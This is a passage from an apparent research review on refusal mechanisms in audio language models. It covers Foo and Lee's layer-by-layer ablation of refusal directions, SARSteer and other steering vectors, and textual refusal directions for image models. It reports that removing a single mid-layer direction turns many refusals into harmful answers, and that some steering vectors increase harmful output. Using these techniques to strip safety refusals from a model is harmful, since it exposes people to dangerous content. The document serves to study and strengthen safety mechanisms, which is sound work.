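A monitor only needs a layer where harmful and harmless requests have different representations, but steering a model towards refusal also requires that a change at that layer affects the answer. In September 2026, Foo and Lee tested in five audio language models whether refusal of a spoken request depends on the audio components or on the safety-trained text backbone. They fitted a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests at several points in each model, removed it at one point at a time, and measured how much this reduced the model's tendency to refuse.

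### Matched subjects, unmatched phrasing

The 588 harmful prompts cover 14 categories, with 498 from AdvBench, 79 from HarmBench and 11 from JailbreakBench. One synthetic voice reads every prompt. Each harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one on the same subject, so a direction can't separate the two groups by subject alone. But the groups differ in phrasing as well as harm, because the harmless prompts come from a fixed set of templates and the harmful ones are naturally phrased commands.

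Foo and Lee hold out whole categories to check that a direction works beyond the prompts used to fit it. In the main split, they fit on 350 pairs and test on the other 238, which cover drugs, cyberattacks, fraud, and biological and chemical harms. In a second split, they leave out one category at a time and pool the results over 584 pairs. The drugs category has only four pairs, too few for its own test. A direction that responds only to one category's vocabulary should fail both tests, but one that responds to template phrasing could still pass, because the harmless prompts in every category use the same templates.

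Qwen2.5-Omni gets the most detailed tests. The other four models are Audio Flamingo 3, Voxtral Mini, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5. Audio Flamingo 3 has the same Qwen2.5-7B backbone as Qwen2.5-Omni, while Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 are built on Llama 3.1.

### The refusal margin

Generating and judging a full answer after every intervention would be slow, so Foo and Lee mostly measure the model's scores for the first token of its answer. They compare a set $\mathcal R$ of words that typically open a refusal with a set $\mathcal C$ that typically open a compliant answer. If $z_t(x)$ is the logit of token $t$ for request $x$, the refusal margin is

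$$G(x)=\log\frac{\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}\exp z_r(x)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\exp z_c(x)}.$$

The refusal list contains "I", "I'm", "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "As", "Cannot", "No" and "Apolog". The compliance list contains "Sure", "Here", "Certainly", "Okay", "To", "Yes" and "Of". Foo and Lee fixed both lists before running any intervention and used them for every model.

The margin is the natural logarithm of the total probability of the refusal openers divided by that of the compliance openers. If the refusal openers have a total probability of 0.90 and the compliance openers 0.03, the ratio is 30 and the margin is about 3.4. A margin of zero means that the two groups are equally likely. Lowering the margin by 1 divides the ratio by about 2.7, and lowering it by 7 divides the ratio by about 1,100.

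The margin is based on work on text models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability of refusal openers with that of all other tokens. Foo and Lee's version counts only tokens on its two lists, so the margin can be positive even when the most likely first word is one on neither list, such as "Creating".

Because the first token is only a proxy for the full answer, Foo and Lee compared the sign of the margin with labels based on the full text for 180 of Qwen2.5-Omni's outputs. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the 120 outputs produced without ablation, and a classifier from HarmBench labelled the 60 produced with it. The sign matched the label for 81% of all outputs and for 97% of those with a margin above 3 or below −3. It matched for only 70% of the ablated outputs, whose margins are mostly near zero, so the proxy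 is least reliable for the outputs produced by the interventions. Foo and Lee did not repeat the check on the other models.

### Results by site in Qwen2.5-Omni

Arditi and colleagues removed one direction at every layer of a model, which shows whether the model can refuse without that direction but not which layers matter. Foo and Lee instead fit a separate direction at each layer and remove it at that layer alone. They fit each direction at the last position of the prompt but remove it at every position. The projector has no equivalent of that last position, so there they fit the direction on the average of the audio frames.

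Before ablation, the margin on the held-out harmful requests averages 6.85, a ratio of about 940 to 1 in favour of refusal. The table shows how much each ablation lowers the margin.

| Where the direction is removed | Change in margin, four categories held out | Refusal ratio divided by | Change in margin, one category held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.013 | 1.01 | −0.005 |
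| Projector, 16 directions | −0.14 | 1.15 | – |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 | 1.11 | −0.12 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 | 12 | −3.29 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 | 1,200 | −7.53 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 | 9,800 | – |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 | 230 | −4.96 |

Removing the layer-16 direction brings the average margin to −0.25, which means compliance openers are slightly more likely than refusal openers. Removing random directions changes the average margin by at most 0.02 at any site.

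The effect rises from layer 14, is strongest in layers 15 to 18, and is still about half its maximum at layer 26 of 28. Arditi and colleagues excluded directions from the last fifth of a model because removing a direction so close to the output might simply stop the model from producing the word "I". Their rule would exclude layers 23 and above here, and the effect at layer 26 may partly come from suppressing that word.

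Layers 16 and 17 are 57% and 61% of the way up the backbone. In the four Qwen text models that Arditi and colleagues studied, the most effective directions came from layers 53% to 78% of the way up. This agreement is only rough evidence of a common mechanism, because Arditi and colleagues looked for the layer that gave the best direction, while the audio study looked for the layer where removing the direction has the largest effect.

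### Readable at layer 8, with little effect there

Foo and Lee measured an AUROC of at least 0.997 at all four backbone layers they tested, including layer 8. But ablating the refusal direction at layer 16 has about 70 times the effect of ablating it at layer 8. AUROC therefore gives a developer no basis for choosing between these two layers for steering.

Other researchers have found similar gaps in text models. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits the removal test to Elazar and colleagues, who found a property's direction with a linear probe, removed it and measured how much the model's performance changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe for truthfulness and found that the features closest to the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour.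 *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested six sizes of the Pythia text model at eight points in training. Probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 throughout, but in 43 of the 48 combinations, adding the probe's direction affected the answer no more than adding random directions did. That experiment compares stages of training rather than layers, so it supports the general distinction between detecting a property and changing the model's behaviour, but not the choice of any particular layer for steering.

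Although ablation at layer 8 has only a small effect, the vectors there may still contain information that later layers use to detect that a request is harmful. The request's words remain in the vectors after ablation, and later layers can use them to produce a refusal signal. Suppose, in an invented example, that the refusal direction is the same at every layer, that a harmful request has a coordinate of 2 along it at layer 8, and that layers 9 to 16 add another 18 as they process the words. Removing the direction at layer 8 leaves 18 of the 20 units at layer 16, while removing it at layer 16 leaves none.

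Foo and Lee measure AUROC on 177 held-out pairs from the same categories as the fitting pairs, but they measure ablation on new categories. A direction fitted at layer 8 might separate the categories it was fitted on better than new ones. Measuring its AUROC on the new categories would show whether this explains any of the gap.

Layer 8, the earliest backbone layer tested in this model, is already in the range where Yang and colleagues found spoken intent readable. Foo and Lee report no AUROC for the projector.

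### Removing layers 8 to 15 together

Later layers might also compensate for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes such self-repair in text models recalling facts. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, another contributed more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for individual attention heads in a range of models, but the repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts.

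There is also evidence of self-repair in refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for features whose removal makes a text model answer harmful prompts. They found 110 in Llama 3.1 8B, but 77 of these were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter. Removing all 110 produced harmful answers to about 70% of 861 prompts. Leaving the inactive features in place reduced the share to 43%, probably because they switch on after the others are removed and keep the refusal going.

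To look for similar self-repair in Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee removed the directions at layers 8 to 15 together. The margin fell by 6.01, compared with 7.07 when they removed only the layer 16 direction in the same run. Early and middle layers therefore matter jointly, but this is weak evidence of self-repair because layer 15, which is among the layers with the strongest individual effects, might account for the whole change. Removing the directions only at layers 8 to 13 would avoid this problem.

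Even then, a large joint effect would not prove self-repair. In the invented example, removing the direction at every layer from 8 to 15 would also erase most of the signal, although no layer compensates. A more direct test would ablate layer 8 and measure the coordinate at layer 16. If the later layers made up for the loss, they would add 20 units instead of their usual 18.

### How much of the effect comes from phrasing

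The effect of −7.10 may partly reflect the difference between natural commands and template-generated prompts. Foo and Lee therefore refitted the direction using naturally phrased harmless prompts from XSTest. The effect at layer 16 fell to −1.79, about a quarter of the original. That still divides the refusal ratio by 6, but it is smaller than the threshold they had used to define the causal band (3.55, half the original layer-16 effect). At layer 8 the refitted direction changed the margin by only −0.03, so the effect is still much larger at layer 16 than at layer 8.

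The effect of harm may lie between −1.79 and −7.10. The −1.79 figure may be too small because the model may represent XSTest's harmless prompts, which sound alarming, partly as requests to refuse. Subtracting their average would then remove some of the refusal signal from the direction. Consistent with this, harmless XSTest prompts in two other synthetic voices gave effects of −2.86 and −2.93, compared with −6.75 and −7.58 for the corresponding unsafe ones. XSTest prompts also don't match the harmful prompts in subject, which adds differences unrelated to harm.

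The random directions are also a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost anything the model uses. Foo and Lee planned a stricter control in advance, in which they fitted directions between two sets of harmless prompts. Across eight such directions, the margin changed by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most. The average is far below the original effect, but the maximum slightly exceeds the effect of the refitted direction. They judged this control ambiguous under the rule they had set beforehand, and describe the direction as linked to refusal rather than specific to harm.

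That description also fits the readout position, because Zhao and colleagues found that the end of a text prompt reflects refusal more than harmfulness. A direction fitted at the last audio position might therefore behave differently, but Foo and Lee did not test one.

### Putting the signal back

Foo and Lee also tested whether restoring the signal restores the margin. They recorded each request's coordinate along the layer-16 direction at the last position, removed the direction everywhere, then added the recorded amount back at every position. On average this recovered 95% of the lost margin, while adding back a random coordinate recovered none.

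The high recovery is partly expected, because at the last position the procedure restores almost exactly what it removed, apart from a small change caused by rescaling the vector's length. The other positions receive the last position's coordinate instead of their own, and recovery is still nearly complete. Their original coordinates at layer 16 therefore seem to matter little for the first token.

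Adding the direction to harmless requests is a more independent test. Foo and Lee added an amount equal to the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, and the margin rose by 7.24. Random directions lowered it by 0.24. The layer-16 direction can therefore push the first token towards refusal or away from it.

### From typed requests to spoken ones

If speech and text share a refusal mechanism, removing a direction fitted on typed requests should also reduce refusals of spoken ones. Foo and Lee passed the same prompts to Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone as text, without using the audio components, and fitted a second layer-16 direction. They then removed each direction while the model processed the other kind of input.

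| Direction | Input | Effect, compared with a direction fitted on that input |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on text | Speech | 99% |
| Fitted on speech | Text | 73% |

The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.76, so they are about 40° apart. If $a$ is the speech direction and $t$ the text direction, both of length one, then

$$a=0.76\,t+0.65\,u,$$

where $u$ is perpendicular to $t$. Removing the text direction leaves the second part untouched, yet it lowers the margin as much as removing the speech direction. This suggests that $u$, the part of the speech direction with no counterpart in text, has little to do with refusal. It might encode the sound of the voice or another difference between the two sets of recordings. The transfer is all the more notable because Lin and colleagues report that steering methods designed for text models fail on audio input.

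Shared wording could explain some of this transfer, because every recording is a word-for-word reading of its written prompt. Foo and Lee therefore had a language model paraphrase prompts. They kept a paraphrase only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for preserving the intent in a separate judgement and its word overlap with the original (shared tokens divided by all distinct tokens in the two versions) was below 0.3. They fitted the direction on 541 other pairs and tested it on 47 paraphrased recordings.

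The effect on the paraphrases was 75% of the effect on the original recordings of the same requests (95% confidence interval, 65% to 84%), so the direction depends on more than particular words. But the paraphrases may change the vocabulary without changing the form. If they are still direct commands, a direction that partly detects commands would transfer to them too. The test also doesn't rule out that the models transcribe speech internally, in which case the transfer would be real but the sound itself would play little role.

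The results don't directly show that Qwen2.5-Omni inherited this mechanism from its original text model. The "text" direction comes from the backbone of the finished audio model, whose weights the Qwen Team had trained further on audio. Fitting a direction on the original Qwen2.5-7B and removing it from the audio model would be a better test. DeSTA offers some evidence of inheritance because its developers kept the backbone frozen, so any refusal mechanism in the backbone must predate the audio components. However, DeSTA inserts a transcript of the speech into the prompt, so its refusals may be responses to ordinary text.

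### The part played by the audio components

The audio components still matter despite the near-zero result at the projector. When Foo and Lee set the encoder's entire output to zero, which left the model with no request to refuse, the margin fell by an average of 4.7 over 16 recordings.

Setting vectors to zero also gives the backbone an input unlike anything in its training, which could itself affect the first token. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, replace recordings with silence for this reason. Silence removes the speech but still produces a normal encoder output of the same length. It would be a useful check here, especially because zeroing the output lowers the margin less than removing the layer-16 direction does. One possible reason is that a model given no intelligible speech may begin with "I'm sorry, I didn't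 catch that", which counts as a refusal opener.

Removing a direction from the projector's output deletes much less information than removing the whole recording. The backbone still receives the words and can use them to detect that the request is harmful. Qwen2.5-Omni's two-second encoder blocks and frame averaging could also make any harm signal at the projector hard to capture in one direction.

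Foo and Lee tried to address this by removing up to 16 directions at once, including those along which the harmful recordings varied most. The effect was still at most 2% of the layer-16 effect. However, these added directions may mostly describe voices and speech sounds, and removing the same directions from every frame can miss a signal whose direction changes with the words. A stronger test would replace the projector's output for a harmful recording, a few frames at a time, with its output for a harmless one.

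Removing a direction inside the encoder also left the margin unchanged, but this result has almost no value as evidence because the ablation hardly changed what the backbone received. Only 2% to 3% of the removed component survived the encoder's final normalisation and pooling.

Fine-tuning provides better evidence of the backbone's importance. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned the backbones of three audio models on harmless spoken questions, leaving the audio encoders unchanged. In Audio Flamingo 3, the share of spoken AdvBench prompts that drew a harmful answer rose from 8% to as much as 32%. The encoder gave the same output as before, so the increase must have come from the backbone. At layer 26, activations along a direction separating refused from answered prompts also fell from about 186 to about 8.

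In that experiment, fine-tuning Audio Flamingo 3 on written transcripts of a quarter of the same questions reduced harmful answers to 2%, while fine-tuning on the recordings raised them to 20%. Refusal can therefore depend on how the audio components encode a request for the backbone, as well as on the backbone's weights.

### From the margin to the written answer

The largest effects in the other four models are also in the middle or later layers of the backbone. When Foo and Lee removed a direction at the interface, the margin changed by −0.004 in Voxtral, −0.07 in DeSTA and +0.40 in Ultravox. The DeSTA result was predictable because the inserted transcript bypasses the interface.

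Finally, the researchers tested whether the change in the margin carried over to the full answer. They generated answers of up to 512 tokens and used the HarmBench classifier to count how many of the original refusals became harmful answers.

| Model | Refuses harmful speech | Margin before ablation | Layer ablated | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
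| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | 16 of 28 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | 20 of 28 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | 18 of 30 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | 20 of 32 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA | 87% | 8.18 | 20 of 32 | −6.03 | 0% |

Ablation changes the margin most in Ultravox, but only a tenth of Ultravox's refusals become harmful answers, and none of DeSTA's do. A likely reason is that these models start with higher margins. Subtracting the change from the starting value leaves a margin of about 5.4 for Ultravox and 2.2 for DeSTA, both still in favour of refusal. These are rough estimates, because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs.

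The starting margin can't explain everything, because the same subtraction puts Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral below zero, yet most of their refusals don't become harmful answers. A model can open with "Here" and then give harmless advice, or begin to comply and then decline. The table also counts only harmful answers, so the last column would leave out any refusal that became a harmless answer.

Removing a direction at one layer is also a mild intervention. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer, refusals fell sharply in all 13 text models they tested, including Llama 3 8B, which is closely related to the backbone in Ultravox and DeSTA. Applying the same procedure to the audio models would show whether their refusals persist because the direction is incomplete or because it was removed at only one layer.

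The comparison between models has further weaknesses. Foo and Lee decided in advance that a model should refuse at least 70% of harmful requests and answer at least 80% of harmless ones, but Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral refuse too few harmful requests. Foo and Lee also fitted and tested Audio Flamingo 3's direction on the same 41 refused prompts, so its change in margin is not comparable with the other models'.

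### LLaMA-Omni, the excluded model

Foo and Lee excluded a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused almost nothing, which left little refusal for ablation to reduce.

Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) found in *VoiceBench* that LLaMA-Omni refused 98% of AdvBench prompts when they were typed but only 11% when they were spoken. LLaMA-Omni and Ultravox both have backbones that come from Llama 3.1 8B, yet Ultravox refuses 83% of the harmful speech in Foo and Lee's test. So a backbone that refuses typed requests does not guarantee that an audio model will refuse spoken ones.

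Excluding LLaMA-Omni was necessary, but it limits what the results show about unsafe models. The five remaining models each refuse at least 60% of harmful spoken requests, so speech often activates their refusal mechanisms. LLaMA-Omni's backbone may still have a refusal direction that spoken requests don't activate. Fitting a direction on typed requests and measuring how far spoken ones move along it at each layer would show where the two kinds of request diverge.

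### Where refusal depends on a direction and where it arises

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the first-token margin depends on the fitted directions at layers 14 to 26, but the computation that produces refusal could happen earlier. If layers 9 to 15 detect that a request calls for refusal and write the result into the residual stream, removing that result at layer 16 will have a large effect even though layer 16 computed none of it. Locating the computation would require disabling individual attention heads or feed-forward components and checking which ones write the signal.

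The signal might also span more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimising their effect on a text model's output, rather than by subtracting average activations. They found several directions that affected refusal independently, as well as cone-shaped regions in which every direction affected it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) finds that different kinds of refusal, such as safety refusals and admissions that the model lacks an ability, have different directions, and that ablation leaves several refusal components in place.

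A small effect at layer 8 is therefore evidence only about the direction that Foo and Lee removed. Another direction at that layer could matter more, and the search method from Wollschläger and colleagues could be used to look for it. The same limit applies to the projector, where a signal might be nonlinear or depend on a word's position in the recording.

The contrast between layer 16 and the projector also appeared with three more synthetic voices. Foo and Lee did not test recordings of people, who hesitate, correct themselves and speak over background noise. Clear readings of written prompts are easy to transcribe, so the models may process them more like typed requests than they would ordinary conversation.

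## SARSteer: steering with directions taken from speech and from text

Foo and Lee mostly made refusal less likely, by removing a direction. A safety intervention has to make a model refuse harmful requests it would otherwise answer. Lin and colleagues first tried this with vectors computed from speech and got more harmful answers. They then built SARSteer, which uses a vector based on a written refusal. They concluded from the earlier failure that speech activations cannot support safety steering, but their experiments don't establish that.

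### Two vectors computed from speech

The main dataset has 350 harmful questions adapted from Figstep, a safety benchmark for image models. Each is paired with a harmless version in similar words, and OpenAI's text-to-speech system converts both to audio. Every recording comes with the same written instruction to answer the spoken question with detailed steps. Lin and colleagues use 100 pairs to compute the vectors and the other 250 for testing.

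At each backbone layer, they take the hidden vector at the last position of the prompt and compute two differences of means:

$$v_{\text{h2s}}=\mu_{\text{harmless}}-\mu_{\text{harmful}},\qquad v_{\text{c2r}}=\mu_{\text{refused}}-\mu_{\text{answered}}.$$

The first is a harmful-to-harmless vector. The second is a compliance-to-refusal vector, which compares the harmful questions the model refused with those it answered. While the model generates its answer, they add 0.1 times each layer's vector at that layer, steering every layer without searching for the best one.

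The table shows the percentage of harmful spoken questions that drew a harmful answer, as judged by a language model.

| Model | Test | No steering | Harmful-to-harmless | Compliance-to-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Figstep | 51.6% | 84.0% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | SORRY-Bench | 27.5% | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| Kimi-Audio | Figstep | 15.6% | 72.4% | 30.7% |
| Kimi-Audio | SORRY-Bench | 12.5% | 55.0% | 21.6% |

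### A vector from a written refusal

For SARSteer, Lin and colleagues run each of the 100 harmful recordings twice, once with the usual written instruction and once with "I cannot assist with that." added to it. The refusal vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$\hat v=\mu_{\text{with refusal text}}-\mu_{\text{without}}.$$

Each recording appears on both sides of the subtraction, so most of what the speech contributes should cancel.

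They call this vector text-derived, although the model processes speech in both runs. *Nudging Hidden States* (Ieong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds vectors the same way, using a written cue to reason step by step, but calls them speech-derived. Its text-derived vectors involve no recordings. Across four audio models, the speech-derived vectors raised accuracy on spoken reasoning questions by an average of 1.4 percentage points over prompting alone, and the text-derived ones by 2.5. These gains are small and concern reasoning, but they suggest that what differs between the two runs matters more than whether speech is present. SARSteer contrasts two written prompts, while the failed vectors contrast different recordings.

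Steering towards refusal can also make a model refuse harmless requests. To limit this, Lin and colleagues apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the activations for 100 harmless recordings. They put the top ten directions in the columns of a matrix $U$ and remove the part of the refusal vector that lies along them:

$$v_\perp=\hat v-UU^{\top}\hat v.$$

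If the refusal vector is $(6,2,3)$ and harmless requests vary mainly along the first coordinate, removing that direction leaves $(0,2,3)$. SARSteer then scales this vector by 0.1 and adds it at that layer.

This step seems useful, because without it steering reduced harmful answers about as much but distinguished less well between harmful and harmless questions. Lin and colleagues also compared it with a simpler alternative, which projects the average harmless activation onto $\hat v$ and subtracts the result. That projection is parallel to $\hat v$, so subtracting it can only change the vector's length or reverse it. The alternative's poor results are therefore not evidence that principal component analysis is essential.

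The reason this step helps is less clear. SARSteer adds the same vector to every request, so any selectivity must come from the model's response to it. Lin and colleagues argue that the vector hardly affects harmless requests because their activations lie mostly in the removed directions. But its effect on refusal depends on which directions change the refusal score. If that score is the third coordinate in the example, adding $(0,2,3)$ to a harmless vector $(5,0,0)$ raises it by 3, even though the harmless vector lies entirely along the removed direction.

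The SARSteer paper also reports the overlap between the final vector and individual activations. The overlap was higher on average for harmful questions than for harmless ones, but it was positive for only 6% of the harmful questions and none of the harmless ones. In the paper's approximation, this overlap does not determine how much steering changes the refusal score.

### Refusals, over-refusals and general ability

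SARSteer reduced the rate of harmful answers on Figstep from 51.6% to 10.8% in Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 10.0% in Kimi-Audio. On SORRY-Bench, the rate fell to 13.4% in Qwen2-Audio and 6.1% in Kimi-Audio.

To account for over-refusal, Lin and colleagues report a balanced refusal rate, which averages the share of harmful questions refused and the share of harmless questions not refused. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 50%. On the Figstep pairs, SARSteer raised this rate from 70.2% to 80.0% in Qwen2-Audio and from 61.4% to 88.8% in Kimi-Audio. Scores on AirBench, a general test of audio models marked out of 10, changed little, from 7.43 to 7.53 in Qwen2-Audio and from 7.20 to 7.10 in Kimi-Audio.

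For three newer models, the researchers also report the share of harmless questions refused, which lets readers calculate the share of harmful ones refused. All figures below are for Figstep.

| Model and measure | No steering | Harmful-to-harmless | Compliance-to-refusal | SARSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, harmful refused | 43.6% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, harmless refused | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
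| Qwen2.5-Omni, harmful answers | 42.0% | 58.8% | 52.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni, harmful refused | 91.6% | 31.2% | 48.8% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni, harmless refused | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni, harmful answers | 7.2% | 62.8% | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| Voxtral Mini, harmful refused | 43.2% | 30.8% | 36.0% | 39.2% |
| Voxtral Mini, harmless refused | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Voxtral Mini, harmful answers | 34.0% | 50.8% | 26.8% | 30.0% |

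SARSteer clearly helped Qwen2.5-Omni, raising its refusal rate on harmful questions by 18 percentage points while the model still answered nearly all the harmless ones. AdaShield, a defensive written prompt, cut harmful answers further, to 25.2%, but made the model refuse 54.4% of harmless questions. In Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral, SARSteer reduced harmful answers by only 2 and 4 points (5 and 10 of the 250 questions), and refusals of harmful questions also fell slightly.

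SARSteer was also less selective in other tests. In MiDashengLM, another audio model, it eliminated harmful answers on Figstep, but the refusal rates for harmful and harmless questions then differed by only 6.4 points. When Liao and colleagues later retrained SARSteer on Qwen2-Audio, it raised the refusal rate by 41.6 points for harmless requests that sound alarming.

The two measures of harm sometimes disagree. Without steering, Qwen2-Audio refused 62.0% of the harmful Figstep questions and gave harmful answers to 51.6%. These total more than 100%, so at least 13.6% of the answers must have been counted as both refusals and harmful. Lin and colleagues identify refusals by a list of phrases that includes "avoid" and "It's important to note", which could easily appear in a harmful answer. The language-model judge also makes mistakes. In a check of 500 answers, it had marked 43 as unsafe that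 people considered safe, typically because a refusal went on to discuss the subject harmlessly.

### Why the harmful-to-harmless vector should reduce refusal

Lin and colleagues trace the harmful-to-harmless vector to Arditi and colleagues' work on text models. But Arditi and colleagues induced refusal by adding the opposite vector, harmful minus harmless. Adding the harmful-to-harmless vector should instead make a model answer a harmful question as it would a harmless one.

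Suppose a model refuses any request whose coordinate along some direction exceeds 6, and this coordinate averages 10 for harmful requests and 2 for harmless ones. The vector from the harmful average to the harmless average has a coordinate of −8. Adding the full vector moves a typical harmful request from 10 to 2, so the model answers it.

This happened in Qwen2.5-Omni, where the vector reduced refusals of harmful questions from 43.6% to 1.6%. The vector barely changed general abilities in the two models tested on AirBench, where Qwen2-Audio's score went from 7.43 to 7.32 and Kimi-Audio's from 7.20 to 7.21. So the increase in harmful answers suggests that the speech-derived vector affects refusal rather than being useless noise.

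Lin and colleagues don't report trying the obvious follow-up, which is to reverse the vector's sign. In the example, this would move a harmful request that the model would normally answer from 5 to 13, and the model would refuse it. It would also move a typical harmless request from 2 to 10, so even if the reversed vector worked, one would still need a way to keep the model from refusing harmless requests.

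The compliance-to-refusal vector is harder to explain this way. It points from answered questions to refused ones, so steering with it should increase refusals, but refusals of harmful questions fell in all three newer models. This is the best evidence that steering with speech contrasts is difficult.

Several features of the experiment could still explain the failure. Refused and answered questions may differ in subject, so the vector may partly encode, for example, the difference between weapons and fraud. The phrase list may also have misclassified some harmful answers as refusals. The groups can also be very unequal in size. If Qwen3-Omni answered the 100 questions used to fit the vector at the same rate as the test questions, it would have answered only about eight of them.

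Speech vectors can also have reliable effects that don't match their labels. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built vectors for three emotion labels from recordings, and all of them pushed a speech model's voice towards sounding happy, while four random vectors had almost no effect. In text models, steering along a feature unrelated to safety, such as one for Portuguese, can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Random vectors of the same length would therefore have been a useful control for Lin and colleagues.

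The speech vectors did reduce harmful answers in some models. In Voxtral, the compliance-to-refusal vector reduced them from 34.0% to 26.8%, more than SARSteer did. In Qwen2-Audio-Base, a version without instruction training, both speech vectors reduced harmful answers on Figstep from 62.8% to about 46%, although the balanced refusal rate stayed near 50%.

### Whether separation prevents steering

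Lin and colleagues explain the failure with a t-SNE plot of Qwen2-Audio's activations. For typed questions, harmful and harmless examples overlap in shallow layers and separate in intermediate ones. For spoken questions, they appear separate at every layer. The researchers take this to mean that there is no shared space through which to steer.

A t-SNE plot can't establish this. t-SNE plots high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay together, but it distorts larger distances, so the width of a gap is unreliable. A linear probe tested on held-out pairs would measure separation more directly.

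Perfect separation wouldn't rule out steering, because adding the difference between the harmless and harmful averages to the harmful average gives the harmless one, however far apart they are. Typed questions are also separable in the intermediate layers, where Lin and colleagues consider steering feasible. Foo and Lee's layer-16 direction both separates harmful from harmless speech and strongly affects the first token.

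Lin and colleagues also use centred kernel alignment to compare harmful questions with their harmless versions. The linear version of the score is 0.06 for speech and 0.67 for text. This score doesn't measure the gap between the two sets either, because it would be 1 if every harmless vector equalled its harmful partner plus the same shift, however large. A low score suggests that the change from harmful to harmless varies from pair to pair. An average vector would then suit many questions poorly, which is a more plausible reason for weak steering than the gap itself.

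The early separation could come from wording. If the harmless versions often contain words like "official" or "legal", vocabulary alone would distinguish the groups. Such cues could appear earlier for speech than for text because the encoder combines information across the recording before the backbone starts. Billa's probe could already decode characters at the point where speech enters Qwen2-Audio's backbone. Lin and colleagues similarly suggest that the encoder's extensive processing causes the difference between speech and text.

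Speech synthesis could also be a cause, because the two groups of clips could differ in length, loudness or intonation even though the same system produced both. Lin and colleagues report no baseline that uses only word counts or duration. If the early-layer vectors mostly encode such differences, steering every layer adds them to the model along with any signal related to refusal.

### How the Qwen2.5-Omni results could both be right

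Foo and Lee raised the refusal margin by adding a speech-derived direction to harmless requests, but Lin and colleagues' speech vectors failed. The choice of model can't fully explain this disagreement, because Lin and colleagues' vectors failed in Qwen2.5-Omni too. Both studies compute their vectors at the last position of the prompt, but they differ in many other ways.

| | Lin and colleagues, harmful-to-harmless vector | Foo and Lee |
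|---|---|---|
| Vector | Harmless minus harmful | Harmful minus harmless |
| Harmless examples | Reworded harmful questions | Template prompts on the same subjects |
| Layers steered | All | Layer 16 |
| Strength | 0.1 times the difference at each layer | The full difference, once |
| Positions steered | Generated tokens | Prompt |
| Requests steered | Harmful | Harmless |
| Outcome | Complete answer | Scores for the first token |

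The opposite sign is enough to reconcile the main results. One study moved harmful requests towards the harmless average and got fewer refusals, and the other moved harmless requests towards the harmful average and got a higher refusal margin. The sign doesn't explain the compliance-to-refusal result, but the remaining differences between the studies could help explain it.

Steering many layers can have a large total effect even with the factor of 0.1, because each addition stays in the residual stream. If all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Omni had the same vector, the additions would total 2.8 times that vector. Real vectors differ in size and direction between layers, so this is only a rough comparison.

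It also matters which token positions are steered. *Steering Speech-Language Models* (2026) compares steering all positions with steering all except the audio positions, because changing the audio positions could blur or destroy the content of the recording. Steering only generated tokens avoids this problem, but it may not affect the first token if it starts after the model has processed the prompt.

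Foo and Lee's result doesn't show that a speech-derived vector would make a good defence. They measured the first token of answers to harmless requests, not whether the model went on to refuse harmful requests it would normally answer.

A direct test would use Lin and colleagues' closely worded pairs in Qwen2.5-Omni, reverse the harmful-to-harmless vector and add it at layer 16 alone. Researchers would judge complete answers to harmful and harmless questions, and compare the results with those from random vectors of equal length. More refusals of harmful questions would contradict the claim that speech activations cannot support safety steering. If refusals of harmless questions also increased, speech activations could support steering, but not selectively.

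### Textual refusal directions for images and video

A refusal direction can also be computed entirely from typed prompts. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) subtracted average activations for accepted harmless prompts from those for refused harmful ones. They used the resulting direction to steer five models that accept images, and tested it on images and video but not on audio.

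Steering with the direction often increased refusal of unsafe images but could also cause refusal of harmless ones. At one layer of Gemma 3, the steered model refused 96.4% of harmless images. The researchers found that image inputs could have a large coordinate along the refusal direction regardless of their content. For instance, if an unsafe image has a coordinate of 9 and a harmless one has 7, both look like requests to refuse. If 8 of that comes from the input being an image, subtracting 8 leaves 1 for the unsafe image and −1 for the harmless one, so the two can be separated.

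Their method, MARS, estimates this offset $\mu_0$ by averaging the activations for 128 randomly coloured images. If $d$ is the textual refusal direction, with length one, the method steers only when the corrected activation has a positive coordinate:

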